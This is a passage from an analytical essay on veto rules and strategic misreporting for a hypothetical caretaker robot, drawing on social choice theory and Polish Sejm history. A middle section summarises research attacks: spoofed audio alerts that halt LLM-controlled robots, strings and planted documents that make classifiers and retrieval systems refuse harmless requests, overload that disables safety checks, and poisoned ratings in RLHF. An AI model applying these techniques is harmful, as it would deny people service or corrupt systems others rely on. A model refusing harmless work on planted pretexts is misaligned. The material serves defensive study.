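The weights determine how much of a veto each person has. They work as possibility degrees do in pessimistic utility, so a person with weight w can't pull the group's score below 1 − w. If the hedge would otherwise score 0.7 and the fence 0.5, the hedge still wins with at least 0.6, however strongly a sister with weight 0.4 objects to it. A second theorem adds two axioms: everyone's worst outcome counts equally, and when all but one person are completely happy, the remaining person decides the result. With these axioms, the weights disappear and the rule becomes a plain minimum, so one completely dissatisfied person reduces an action's score to 0.

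Ben Amor and colleagues also show that a group using pessimistic utility gets the same result whether it first works out each person's utility and then takes the lowest, or first finds the least satisfied person in each outcome. The order can matter when the group uses expected utility. In their example, one gamble beats another by 0.47 to 0.42 when the group takes the lowest of its members' expected utilities, but loses by 0.33 to 0.38 when it first takes the lowest utility in each outcome and then calculates the expected value.

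This is a real argument for individual vetoes, but it depends on risk aversion. Anyone who agrees with Giang and Shenoy that ignorance shouldn't always count against an action can reject that assumption, and the conclusion no longer follows. A journal version of the work, *Collective decision making under possibilistic uncertainty* (Ben Amor, Essghaier and Fargier, 2015), also characterises an optimistic counterpart of the rule. More importantly for manipulation, the theorem takes people's preferences as known and assumes that everyone shares the same information about outcomes. It implies that a cautious group can't outvote a person with full weight who would be miserable, but not that the group should believe everyone who claims they would be.

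### Bought vetoes in Poland–Lithuania

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth used something close to the unweighted rule for more than a century. Its nobles were equal in law, and from the mid-seventeenth century any deputy to its parliament, the Sejm, could use the liberum veto to end the session and cancel everything it had passed. The following cases of money offered for a veto come from Kaniewski's study of corruption in the Commonwealth, *Z badań nad zjawiskiem korupcji w nowożytnej Rzeczypospolitej XVII—XVIII wieku*.

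| Year | Buyer | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1681 | French diplomats | Two dignitaries asked for 6,000 livres | A deputy backed by one of them broke up the Sejm |
| 1683 | French diplomats, working with Brandenburg's | 1,000 ducats offered | The attempt failed |
| 1696 | The widowed queen | 600 thalers | A deputy broke up the Sejm |
| 1760 | Prussian and Russian diplomats worked for the break-up | 1,000 ducats | A deputy broke up the Sejm |

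The court worked hard to make the 1683 attempt fail. The king forbade Warsaw's bankers to lend the French money, and the court strengthened the castle guard and threatened to call out the nobles' militia. The French ambassador eventually found a willing deputy, but the court's agents got the deputy drunk on the eve of the last session. In 1696, a deputy refused a rival family's offer of 2,000 thalers to withdraw his protest, although it was more than three times what the queen had paid him to make it.

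Exposing a bribe didn't necessarily help either. In 1744 a deputy named Jan Wilczewski threw a purse on the table and said the Prussian envoy had given it to him as an advance on 3,000 ducats for breaking up the session. He named nine other deputies as accomplices. The royal court, which had prompted the speech, wanted to save the session, so Wilczewski withdrew the charges. Another deputy's opposition then ended the session. Kaniewski blames France and Prussia, which spent 13,000 ducats. Perłakowski (2021), in *Between Liberty and Crisis*, blames Russia and says the reasons for the failure long remained unclear. Whoever the buyer was, the session was just as vulnerable, because any deputy could end it.

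Suppressing objections took more accomplices than raising one. In 1672 Brandenburg wanted the Sejm to confirm two treaties, so its diplomats paid one opponent 150 thalers and gave the speaker 350 to close the session if anyone protested. In another story that Kaniewski retells, a royal treasurer bribed almost the whole chamber to approve his accounts, but one member refused. The treasurer, holding his list of payments, demanded to know whom he had missed. The objector kept quiet because he was on the list. In 1759 the French minister Choiseul wrote that France had paid a great deal to break up Sejms and couldn't have achieved its aims by spending twice as much to keep them going.

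Sejms also failed for reasons other than bribery. Perłakowski says the Czartoryski family broke up the Sejm of 1754 because they feared it would annul a division of estates from which they had profited, so they preferred that it pass nothing. The Sejm of 1746 dispersed when deputies protested against debating by candlelight, and an opposition magnate was behind the obstruction. Only the Sejm of 1736 passed any laws during Augustus III's reign of nearly thirty years.

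The veto also had benefits. *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic* argues that its primary effect was to secure religious freedom and domestic peace in a deeply divided country, at a time of religious wars elsewhere in Europe. The veto rule offers the same protection to a household member whom the others would outvote.

The comparison with the caretaker robot is inexact in two ways. One deputy's objection to a single measure voided everything else the session had agreed, whereas a model in which the person hates painted wood doesn't stop the robot from cutting the hedge. A deputy also didn't have to persuade anyone that his objection was plausible, whereas someone manipulating the robot has to raise a possibility degree to θ. That makes the veto harder to use if the robot checks what it hears, and easier to arrange than a bribe if it doesn't.

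## Evidence from AI systems that stop on a suspected objection

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that attacks an agent applying the veto rule to possible human preferences. The nearest evidence comes from language-model systems that, like the caretaker robot, stop when they merely suspect harm. None of these systems calculates possibility degrees, so the experiments can't show how far a false report would raise one. They do show how easily outsiders can trigger this kind of caution, and the drawbacks of making a system less sensitive.

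### Robots that stop on false alerts

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, simulated a household robot controlled by a vision-language model, a language model that also takes in images. At each decision, the model received a generated picture of a room, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, the conversation so far, and a transcript of audio from the robot's microphone. It chose one of 25 actions, including moving, stopping and alerting a person. The attacker could only add a short safety message to the transcript, for example by playing it through a hidden loudspeaker.

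The experiment tested four models with 15 messages in English and Chinese. It also compared three ways of delivering the operator's instructions. In the first, the operator's speech and background speech shared one transcript. In the second, software marked each speaker as verified or unknown. In the third, the operator typed, and only background speech went into the transcript.

When the models had no defence, the five most effective false messages stopped the robot in 71% of trials with Gemini-3-Flash, 70% with GPT-5-Nano, 45% with InternVL3.5 and 84% with Qwen3-VL. Without a false message, undefended models stopped in fewer than 0.5% of trials.

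These rates are weaker evidence about inflated objections than they appear, because the five most effective messages were all commands to stop. A robot can obey a stranger's command without changing its view of what anyone wants. Descriptions of a hazard are more like an inflated objection. Averaged over all models, defences and deployment modes, they stopped the robot in 1.7% to 10.9% of trials, compared with 33.9% for the most effective command.

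The most effective hazard description was of a fault inside the motor. Steinberg and Gal think it worked because the model couldn't check the picture for such a fault, as it could for a spill on the floor. This can't be the whole explanation, since a claim about leaking gas, which a camera can't see either, succeeded in only 3.8% of trials. But if they are even partly right, the caretaker robot is vulnerable too, because no picture of the garden shows whether the household treasures the hedge.

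False alerts made the models stop more often in longer conversations. Over four turns, the undefended Qwen model stopped on 87% of the turns that contained a false alert, compared with 28% for isolated decisions. InternVL's rate rose from 18% to 78%. Seeing their own earlier replies seems to have made the models more likely to stop again. A false report could also have a lasting effect on a possibility degree, which stays raised until new evidence lowers it.

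Steinberg and Gal tested whether safety training causes these stops by running a version of the Qwen model with its safety training removed through edits to its weights. It stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary version. They conclude that the weakness comes from the model's general tendency to follow instructions, though they tested this on only one model.

### Different alerts and repeated alerts

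Steinberg and Gal also compared repeating one message with sending different ones. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot stopped.

| Messages in the transcript | Gemini-3-Flash | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL | GPT-5-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 74.2% | 38.3% | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| The same message twice | 75.0% | 35.8% | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| Two different messages | 77.5% | 65.8% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
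| The same message three times | 80.0% | 29.2% | 43.3% | 59.4% |
| Three different messages | 98.3% | 79.2% | 90.0% | 95.6% |

Every model was more likely to stop after different messages than after repeated ones. Steinberg and Gal put the advantage at up to eightfold, but in these figures it ranges from almost nothing to 2.7 times. Two of the models were less likely to stop after repeated messages than after a single message.

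Steinberg and Gal hypothesize that the models take different alerts for independent signs of the same emergency. The models' written reasoning fits this to some extent. When a robot stopped after two different messages, 63% of its explanations mentioned more than one type of signal, compared with 46% after a repeated message. This remains a hypothesis because they didn't examine what happens inside the models.

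The result is relevant to choosing a rule for combining reports. The models' behavior roughly matched the minimum rule when a message was repeated and the product rule when the messages differed.

A designer might deliberately build the same behaviour into a caretaker robot by having it discard duplicates and multiply the rest. This only stops a manipulator who doesn't rephrase the objection. One neighbour could word the same objection in two ways and have it count twice, which wouldn't happen if the robot took the minimum.

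### What it costs to ignore false alerts

The defences in the study were standing instructions that the model received with its task. Steinberg and Gal count seven, but one is the undefended baseline, which tells the model to trust what it hears. The table averages the results for the five most effective messages over the four models. "Any disruption" also counts needless calls for human help and replies in which the robot acknowledges the message instead of doing its task.

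| Instruction to the robot | Hard stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the audio (no defence) | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on registered voices | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Check alerts against the picture | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Become cautious, but don't stop | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Work through four checks first | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Require three signals within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% |

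Telling the robot to distrust all audio prevented most hard stops, but it also made the robot ignore real warnings. It responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards with every model, and to only 0.6% with GPT-5-Nano. None of the instructions kept the robot both available and responsive to real danger.

This trade-off follows partly from the set-up. A false warning and a real one can have the same wording, so an instruction that relies only on the transcript must treat them alike. The set-up is still the right comparison for the caretaker robot, which also can't tell a sincere objection from an insincere one by its wording. Raising θ to resist inflated objections involves the same kind of trade-off.

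The numbers don't carry over, because θ has a known effect on which actions pass, whereas the same instruction affected models very differently. Requiring three signals eliminated hard stops with Gemini but left them at 30% with InternVL.

When the Qwen model was told to distrust audio, it stopped in only 10% of trials, but some form of disruption occurred in 98%, mostly because it kept acknowledging the message. Steinberg and Gal take this as evidence that defences change the form of the disruption without removing it. But the attack added only about 32 percentage points to the disruption they measured without an attack, so most of the disruption came from the instruction and the model.

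The instruction about registered voices failed because the model received only text and couldn't recognise a voice. Steinberg and Gal recommend authenticating the speaker before the transcript reaches the model, but they didn't test this. They found that false messages succeeded 2.2% to 3.9% of the time when the operator typed instructions separately, compared with 4.9% to 14.0% in the two modes where the operator spoke.

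### Safety classifiers that block harmless requests

Many AI services use a separate classifier to check requests and block those that look unsafe. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed that attackers can make such classifiers block harmless requests. They assumed that the attacker could insert a short string of text into the template that a user's software adds to every request.

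Strings of about 30 characters caused Llama Guard 3, an openly available classifier, to block over 97% of requests. This was the main result when the work first appeared in October 2024, and a revised version followed in April 2025. The detailed results give block rates of 98.8% for strings of about 40 characters placed at the end of requests of many kinds, and 83.5% for strings placed at random positions.

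Attackers need access to the classifier's internal parameters to reach those rates. Without it, the attack still caused Llama Guard 3 to block 85.1% of requests, but GPT-3.5 blocked only 52.7% and GPT-4o only 15.5%. Strings developed on Llama Guard 3 caused GPT-4o to block 0.7% of requests.

Zhang and colleagues tried two existing countermeasures. Both reduced the attack's success, but the classifier then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of safe ones. The robots involved the same trade-off, although they are a quite different kind of system.

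The mechanisms are less alike. Many of the strings make little sense to a reader and work because of quirks in the classifier, while an inflated objection works because it sounds like something a person might want. A robot that uses a language model to read messages and assign possibility degrees might have such quirks to exploit, but one that calculates the degrees from answers to fixed questions does not.

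The later paper *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes an attack that stalls these checks without any false alarm. The attacker plants content in data that an agent fetches, which makes the agent's safety model reason at extreme length. The safety model used 13 to 63 times as many tokens (units of text), and delays grew by up to 148 times. Some systems let an action through when the check runs out of resources, so the same attack can switch the protection off. The attack doesn't change any possibility degree, but if a veto agent acts whenever it can't finish checking for objections, overloading it becomes another way to suppress a real one.

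### Documents that make a harmless question look risky

The experiments closest to an inflated objection involve retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before answering a question. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one document for each question they wanted to block. Each document described the question's subject as dangerous or legally restricted so that the model would refuse to answer, but contained no instructions.

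The tests covered nine models and 200 questions from each of three public collections, leaving out questions that a model failed to answer even without an attack. GPT-5.2 refused 76.3%, 68.5% and 94.5% of the remaining questions in the three collections. The lowest refusal rate for any model on any collection was 46.0%. The attacker had no access to the target system and developed the attack documents on a different model.

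Attacks using meaningless strings did much worse on the newer models. In one collection, an older attack of this kind blocked 63.7% of questions on Llama-3-8B but 21.5% on GPT-5.2, while another attack, which used crude malicious instructions, fell from 74.8% to 5.6%. A refusal instruction disguised as a safety warning did better than the planted stories on one collection, but a filter for injected instructions removed almost all of its effect. With that filter in place, the planted stories, which are the attack most like a false objection, still blocked 62.1% of questions on average, compared with 37.1% for the best competing attack in each test.

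Li and colleagues gave the model every document containing the right answer alongside the planted one, and the attack still mostly worked. Retrieving up to ten documents didn't help either, and the attack's success rate even rose with the number retrieved. Language models don't follow the veto rule, under which approving models can't offset a disapproving one, but here they came close to behaving as if they did.

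A plausibility screen hardly helped, since it passed 96.3% of the planted documents in one collection. The neighbour's story about the hedge is plausible, so it would pass too. The screen's failure seems to me the most worrying result for a possibilistic agent, because the screen measures something close to possibility. Asking for a second check on each refusal reduced GPT-5.2's refusals by less than three percentage points in every collection, because the document supplied a reasonable-sounding ground for refusing.

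Documents also transferred well between models. Those developed on Llama-3-8B, a small model, blocked GPT-5.2 from answering 83.3% of one collection's questions. Li and colleagues attribute this to different companies training their models to refuse for similar reasons. Caretaker robots from one manufacturer could also share a weakness if they all had the same list of preference models and the same θ, because a story that stopped one would probably stop the others.

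The comparison has limits. The models refused because of rules about harm and legality, not because they predicted that a particular person would object. Li and colleagues also counted a model's statement that it was unable to answer as a refusal, so some refusals may reflect confusion about the evidence. The attacker also had to know the question in advance, since each document targeted only one. That is difficult with a public question-answering system, but a neighbour who can see that the hedge is overgrown could easily predict the question.

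### Ratings that change a model for everyone

In all these attacks, the false information reaches the system while it is working. People can also corrupt what a system learns about preferences before it acts. Companies train language models partly on users' ratings of their answers, and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could exploit this. The simulated user could write prompts and rate the replies, but couldn't edit the replies or change the training data directly. The user got the model to produce a false statement some of the time and rated that statement favourably whenever it appeared.

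They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them from the attacker. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before training and 65% of the time after training with the more effective version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of its abilities wouldn't have revealed the problem.

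The number of false ratings mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time without any false ratings, and 73% of the time when 100 false ratings were added to 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones mostly concern other subjects and so don't counteract them. Honest answers about other subjects don't lower a possibility degree either, so a household could give a thousand of them about fence paint without making it any less possible that it treasures the hedge.

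The effects were much weaker when the model wrote its own answer. 60% of its programs included an insecure coding practice that the attacker had promoted, but in most tests about the invented animal and the false news, the model went back to its original answers. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were false, it gave the attacker's answer only 16% of the time.

The training method mattered too. The main experiments used a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, the false choice appeared in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of written answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable, but 11% is far below 65%. They also note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test.

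*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found limited effects under DPO. When 10% of the training preference pairs favoured the attacker's response, the attack succeeded in 30% of tests on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. Both models had learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all the corrupted pairs, but this only partly affected what they wrote in reply to new prompts. A veto agent has no such gap between learning a false preference and acting on it, because its rule blocks the action every time an objecting model reaches θ.

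A caretaker robot's possibility degrees would normally concern one household, so a false report to one robot shouldn't affect another. But it could if the manufacturer trains the part that turns remarks into degrees on ratings from all its customers. A few hundred false ratings might then teach every robot to read a casual remark about a hedge as a serious objection. No experiment has tested this, and the weak results under DPO are a reason not to assume it would work.

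People can also bias what a system learns without giving any false answers. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines a public ranking of language models based on users' votes between pairs of answers. A manipulator can change the ranking, though not the models themselves, by asking questions only in a language in which the favoured model does unusually well and voting honestly every time.

Possibility degrees are partly protected against selective honesty. An honest answer about a person's own wishes can't lower the degree of their true preference model, because that model fits the answer. Selective honesty therefore can't suppress a person's own real objection, but it can still block the agent. If every model starts with degree 1, a household member who truthfully answers every question about the fence and avoids every question about the hedge leaves ω₃ fully possible, and the robot won't cut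 the hedge.

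## Which reporting rules people gain by lying to

The owner's son got his fence painted by exaggerating how possible it was that the household treasured the hedge. Whether a lie like this helps the liar depends on the rule that turns reports into a decision. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A robot that considers only one job can use a strategy-proof rule.

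### One proposal against a fixed default

Suppose the robot asks each member of the household whether they object to cutting the hedge, and cuts it only if nobody objects. An objection can only prevent the cutting, so it can only help someone who would rather keep the hedge and can only hurt someone who wants it cut. Each person therefore does best to object exactly when they would rather keep the hedge, whatever the others say. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy.

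The argument holds for any rule under which a stronger objection never turns a refusal into a go-ahead, including the veto and a majority vote. All six methods in the earlier table on the hedge dispute meet this condition when the robot has only an objecting and an accepting model.

The same reasoning applies when people report degrees, with a worse result. Suppose each person reports how possible it is that cutting a hedge would upset them, and a report of 0.5 or more blocks the job. The owner's sister would slightly rather keep the hedge, and her honest figure is 0.3. The robot cuts the hedge if she reports 0.3 but leaves it alone if she reports 1, which she prefers. No lower figure can give her a better result than 1, so reporting 1 is a dominant strategy for anyone who objects. A sister who would be heartbroken to lose the hedge also reports 1, so the robot learns which result each person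 prefers but not how strongly.

One person can make everyone else much worse off by claiming complete certainty. If nine people would each get 0.9 from a cut hedge and 0.4 from an untouched one, a tenth who prefers the untouched hedge by 0.01 can still keep it uncut. Such claims can also break the methods for handling conflict. People who want the hedge cut do best to claim complete certainty too, and when both sides do this, dividing by the highest degree is undefined because that degree is zero. A designer who expects self-interested answers might as well ask a yes-or-no question.

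The guarantee covers only what people say about their own wishes. Suppose the robot asks the neighbour whether the household would object. He does best to say yes whenever he wants the hedge left alone, even if the household wouldn't object, so the robot learns only what the neighbour wants.

### Why a third action brings lying back

Now suppose the robot considers cutting the hedge first and painting the fence second, and does the first job that nobody objects to. The son likes a painted fence best, then a cut hedge, then an untouched garden. If he objects only to jobs he likes less than an untouched garden, he objects to neither, and the robot cuts the hedge. If he objects to cutting the hedge, the robot paints the fence. This time he has lied about the direction of his preference as well as its strength, because he has objected to a job he prefers to an untouched garden.

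With two possible results, an objection to one is support for the other. With three, the robot can't tell whether an objection to the hedge comes from someone who wants the fence painted or from someone who wants nothing done. Considering the fence first would only give the daughter the same reason to lie.

No other rule avoids the problem entirely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, state the theorem for rules that take everyone's ranking of the alternatives, in any combination, and return one alternative. If there are at least three alternatives, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

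- Every alternative wins for some combination of rankings.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person who always gets an alternative they like at least as much as any other.
- The rule is strategy-proof.

A designer can avoid this result by giving up one of the theorem's conditions. The robot could obey the owner alone, or consider only one job, chosen before anyone reports. The second option gives power to whoever picks the job. If the designer knows that people's preferences follow some pattern, the theorem may not apply, because it assumes that any ranking can occur. The theorem also shows only that somebody can gain by lying in some situation, not how often this happens or whether the person would know enough about the others' reports to take advantage.

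A strategy-proof rule that picks a single action without a lottery must ignore the strength of people's preferences, so asking for values as well as rankings doesn't help. Suppose two sets of values put the actions in the same strict order, and the rule chose a different action for each while everyone else's reports stayed fixed. One of those actions would be higher in the order, so a person whose honest report led to the lower one would gain by reporting the other set.

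If the robot picks the option with the highest minimum value across people, a person can sometimes change its choice by misreporting a value. Suppose the owner gives the hedge 0.9, the fence 0.5 and doing nothing 0.4, while the sister gives them 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The lowest values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so the robot cuts the hedge. If the sister lowers her value for the hedge to 0.45, the robot paints the fence, although her ranking hasn't changed.

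### Merging lists of acceptable outcomes

People may have simpler preferences than the theorem allows. Everaere and colleagues study what happens when each person only divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, and a merging operator combines their lists into one list for the group. Because the result can contain several outcomes, they need a way to say when a person has gained. They define three satisfaction indexes:

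| Index | Value |
|---|---|
| Weak drastic | 1 if the person accepts at least one outcome on the merged list, otherwise 0 |
| Strong drastic | 1 if the person accepts every outcome on the merged list, otherwise 0 |
| Probabilistic | The share of the merged list that the person accepts |

In the main example, three friends planning a holiday must decide whether it will be long or short, whether to go to the seaside and whether to go to the mountains, which gives eight possible outcomes. Marie accepts a short stay at home, a short mountain trip or a long trip to both places. Alain accepts the short mountain trip or a long seaside trip. Pierre accepts the short stay at home or the long seaside trip.

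For each friend, the operator measures how far each outcome is from the nearest one that friend accepts. It uses the Hamming distance, which here is the number of the three questions on which two outcomes differ. It then adds up the three friends' distances for each outcome and keeps the outcomes with the lowest total. Each of the four outcomes left out of the table always has a total of at least 3.

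| Outcome | Marie honest | Marie lying | Alain | Pierre | Total, honest | Total, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stay at home | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Short mountain trip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long seaside trip | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Long trip to both | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If Marie is honest, the merged list has three outcomes, including the long seaside trip, which she doesn't accept. She can remove it by falsely reporting that she doesn't accept the long trip to both places. That trip wasn't going to win anyway, but it differs from the seaside trip in only one respect, so reporting that she accepts it makes the seaside trip look nearly acceptable to her. Her lie raises the strong index from 0 to 1 and the probabilistic index from 2/3 to 1. The weak index was already 1.

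### Accept-or-reject distance

The lie works because the operator treats similar outcomes as nearly interchangeable. The drastic distance ignores similarity. It is 0 if two outcomes are identical and 1 otherwise, so a person's distance from an outcome depends only on whether they accept it. With this distance, Marie's honest report produces the same three outcomes as before, but falsely rejecting the long trip to both places doesn't change her distance from the seaside trip.

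Everaere and colleagues prove that merging with the drastic distance is strategy-proof for all three indexes, whatever function combines the distances, as long as the function meets some basic conditions. The most important condition is that the combined distance never falls when one person's distance rises. A person can lie by claiming to reject an outcome she accepts, which can only hurt that outcome, or by claiming to accept one she rejects, which can only help it, so neither lie can improve the merged list for her. If the function adds up the distances, the method is close to approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like.

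If the operator takes the maximum instead, it keeps exactly the outcomes that everyone accepts, if there are any. This is a yes-or-no version of the veto rule. When no outcome suits everyone, the maximum leaves all outcomes tied, whereas the robot would fall back on its default. The robot's version is still strategy-proof for these indexes, because someone unhappy with the default could avoid it only by claiming to accept an action they reject.

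Yet the son gained by vetoing the hedge. He accepts both jobs but would rather have the fence painted than the hedge cut. The indexes don't count this as a gain because they treat everything a person accepts as equally good. The positive result therefore applies only to people who don't care which acceptable outcome they get, and a household probably has few of them.

People can also gain by lying when they find some unacceptable outcomes better than others. Everaere and colleagues test this with a graded index that measures how close the merged list comes to something the person accepts. None of the four main distance-based operators they study is strategy-proof under this index, even when there are only two people and each accepts a single outcome. Suppose Marie would accept only a short stay at home, but the friends can now choose only between a short mountain trip and a long trip to both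 places. Pierre accepts only the long trip. If Marie is honest, she supports neither option and the long trip wins. If she claims to accept the short mountain trip, the two options tie under the drastic distance. The merged list then includes the short mountain trip, which differs from what she wants in one respect, while the long trip differs in three.

### Compromise rewards exaggeration

Some operators are designed to be fair to the person who fares worst. One of these, leximax, compares outcomes by the largest distance from any person and breaks ties by the next largest. Leximax with the Hamming distance can be manipulated under the weak and probabilistic indexes, even with two people who each accept one outcome. It is strategy-proof under the strong index when there are two people, every outcome is available and the potential liar accepts only one.

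Suppose one friend accepts only a short stay at home, and the other only a short trip to both the seaside and the mountains. Leximax chooses the compromises, a short trip to one place or the other, and the first friend accepts neither. If she claims to want a long stay at home, her stated preference is further from her friend's. Six of the eight outcomes then tie for best, including the short stay at home she really wants.

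Everaere and colleagues say that egalitarian operators are more sensitive to manipulation because a small change in one person's report can greatly change the result. Majority operators often ignore reports that are far from the majority view. The caretaker's veto is also egalitarian, so the exact form of the question matters more. The veto can be strategy-proof for people with simple preferences if they are asked only what they accept, but not if the result depends on how far an action is from what they want.

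The proofs also show that, for all the distance-based operators, people never gain on any of the three indexes by claiming to accept more outcomes than they really do. The useful lies involve claiming to accept less. When the operator adds up distances that satisfy the triangle inequality, anyone who can gain on either drastic index can do so by naming a single outcome they really accept and claiming to reject the rest. For the caretaker, the lies to worry about are therefore false objections. Pretending not to mind something doesn't help a person whose own wishes are at stake, although it could still help the gardening firm that sent a message in the owner's name.

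### From lists to possibility degrees

Lists of acceptable outcomes contain less information than the degrees a possibilistic robot uses. Chopra, Ghose and Meyer study a case closer to the robot's in *Social choice theory, belief merging, and strategy-proofness*. Their sources give each possible state of the world a whole-number rank, with lower ranks for more plausible states, a representation they describe as very similar to a possibility distribution. Taking the worst rank any source gives a state corresponds to taking the minimum of its possibility degrees.

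They prove that this rule is strategy-proof if a source gains only when the merged ranks come closer to its true ones. In terms of degrees, if a source honestly gives a model the lowest degree, the merged degree already matches its belief. If another source gives a lower one, the first source can only push the merged degree further down, away from its own view. Withholding a report doesn't help either, and under their strictest measure of closeness, neither does lying as a group.

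A source can gain by lying to a rule that stays near the best rank. Chopra and colleagues study one that takes the best rank and adds 1 if the sources disagree. If one source ranks everything at 1 and the other ranks everything at 2, the merged rank is 2. The first source can bring it down to 1, the rank it believes, by reporting 0.

Manipulators usually care about what the robot does rather than the merged degrees, so this result protects a robot that uses the minimum rule less than it seems to. Suppose the neighbour who overrode the owner's reassurance with a false objection had no idea what the household wanted, and so considered both models fully possible. His lie moved the merged degrees further from that view, so he lost by the measure of Chopra and colleagues. But after renormalisation the robot left the hedge alone, as he wanted.

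Renormalisation can also undo the guarantee. Suppose the neighbour is certain to degree 0.4 that the household would object. His degrees are then 1 for the objecting model and 0.6 for the accepting one. The table shows the merged degrees, divided by the highest, when he is honest and when he claims a certainty of 0.8.

| | Objecting model | Accepting model |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's true view | 1 | 0.6 |
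| Merged, neighbour honest | 0.5 | 1 |
| Merged, neighbour claims 0.8 | 1 | 0.67 |

Exaggerating brings both merged degrees closer to what the person believes. He also gains if the robot raises the top degree to 1 instead of dividing. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the procedure the robot needs when reports conflict.

The theorem also assumes that all sources use the same scale, which Everaere and colleagues warn is a strong assumption for human preferences. They say such rules escape the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because of this assumption, but a common scale can't be the whole explanation. If people care which single action the robot takes, a strategy-proof rule must ignore the strength of their preferences even when everyone uses the same scale. The positive result is possible because it uses a different definition of gain.

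Chopra and colleagues also claim that their framework avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem, which is about combining rankings sensibly, not about lying. To show this, they replace Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. In their version, an option's merged rank should depend only on the ranks the sources give it. The minimum rule satisfies this condition but not Arrow's. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez, 2016) uses conditions closer to Arrow's and recovers an impossibility theorem for ranked states as well, so moving from rankings to degrees doesn't by itself remove the difficulties.

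### Training a system on several people's comparisons

A caretaker robot might learn what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's choices between pairs of actions. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the people making these choices, called labellers, want to influence the result. Each labeller values an action as a weighted sum of its known features, using personal weights. A dishonest labeller answers as if those weights were different.

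They show that MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller, isn't strategy-proof. Their example has two labellers and two actions, and assumes enough data for the method to learn the reported weights exactly.

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1, true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 1, claimed value | 0 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Lower of the two, both honest | 0.5 | 0.375 |
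| Lower of the two, labeller 1 lying | 0 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, the method chooses a. Labeller 1 then makes an inflated objection by pretending to dislike one of a's features, which lowers a's claimed value to 0, and the method switches to b. Consistent with the one-proposal argument, labeller 1 only needs to lie about how much better one action is than the other, not about which is better.

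Averaging can also fail badly. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises a cautious estimate of average reward to allow for errors from limited data. It is unrelated to pessimistic utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeller can make the method choose an action almost worthless to everyone.

An example with eleven labellers illustrates their construction. Ten of them value action a at almost 0.1 each, for a total of nearly 1, and get nothing from action b. The eleventh gets nothing from a and 0.01 from b. Action b also has a prominent feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeller claims to care about that feature as much as the method allows, b's apparent total rises just above a's. The method then chooses b, and the true total falls from nearly 1 to 0.01.

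The disaster depends on the liar having room to exaggerate, because the other ten labellers each use only a tenth of the strength the method allows. If they cared as much as the scale permits, a would total nearly 10 and one lie couldn't overturn it. But in a household where most people care mildly, someone who claims to care enormously could do a lot of damage.

### What strategy-proof training would cost

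Making the method strategy-proof can also greatly reduce the total reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, any strategy-proof method will in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total reward, however much data it has. With ten labellers, that could mean losing 90% of the reward.

The proof turns a vote into a training problem. Each alternative becomes an action with its own feature. Each labeller's favourite is worth 1 to them, their second choice almost 1, and everything else almost 0. A strategy-proof training method would then also be a strategy-proof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a method must either always follow the same labeller or always choose from a fixed set of at most two actions.

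Following one labeller can lose most of the achievable value. Suppose the owner values a cut hedge at 1 and a painted fence at 0.99, while three other people value the fence at 1 and the hedge at almost 0. If the robot follows only the owner, it cuts the hedge, for a total value of about 1. Painting the fence would have given 3.99. A method limited to two actions can do even worse, because everyone's best choices may lie outside the pair.

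Choosing at random doesn't avoid the bound. Gibbard later showed that a strategy-proof lottery can only mix rules that follow one person with rules limited to a fixed pair of alternatives. Suppose every labeller has a different favourite but all share a second choice. Following a randomly chosen labeller gives a total of about 1, while picking the shared second choice would give almost k. If many alternatives could have been the shared second choice, a fixed pair is unlikely to contain it.

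The bound also applies to methods that handle values more complicated than simple sums of features, since those methods would still face the simple cases. It depends more on considering the worst case and on requiring honesty to be the best policy whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound with a median-based method that is approximately strategy-proof when the available policies meet an extra condition. Other researchers use payments to avoid it.

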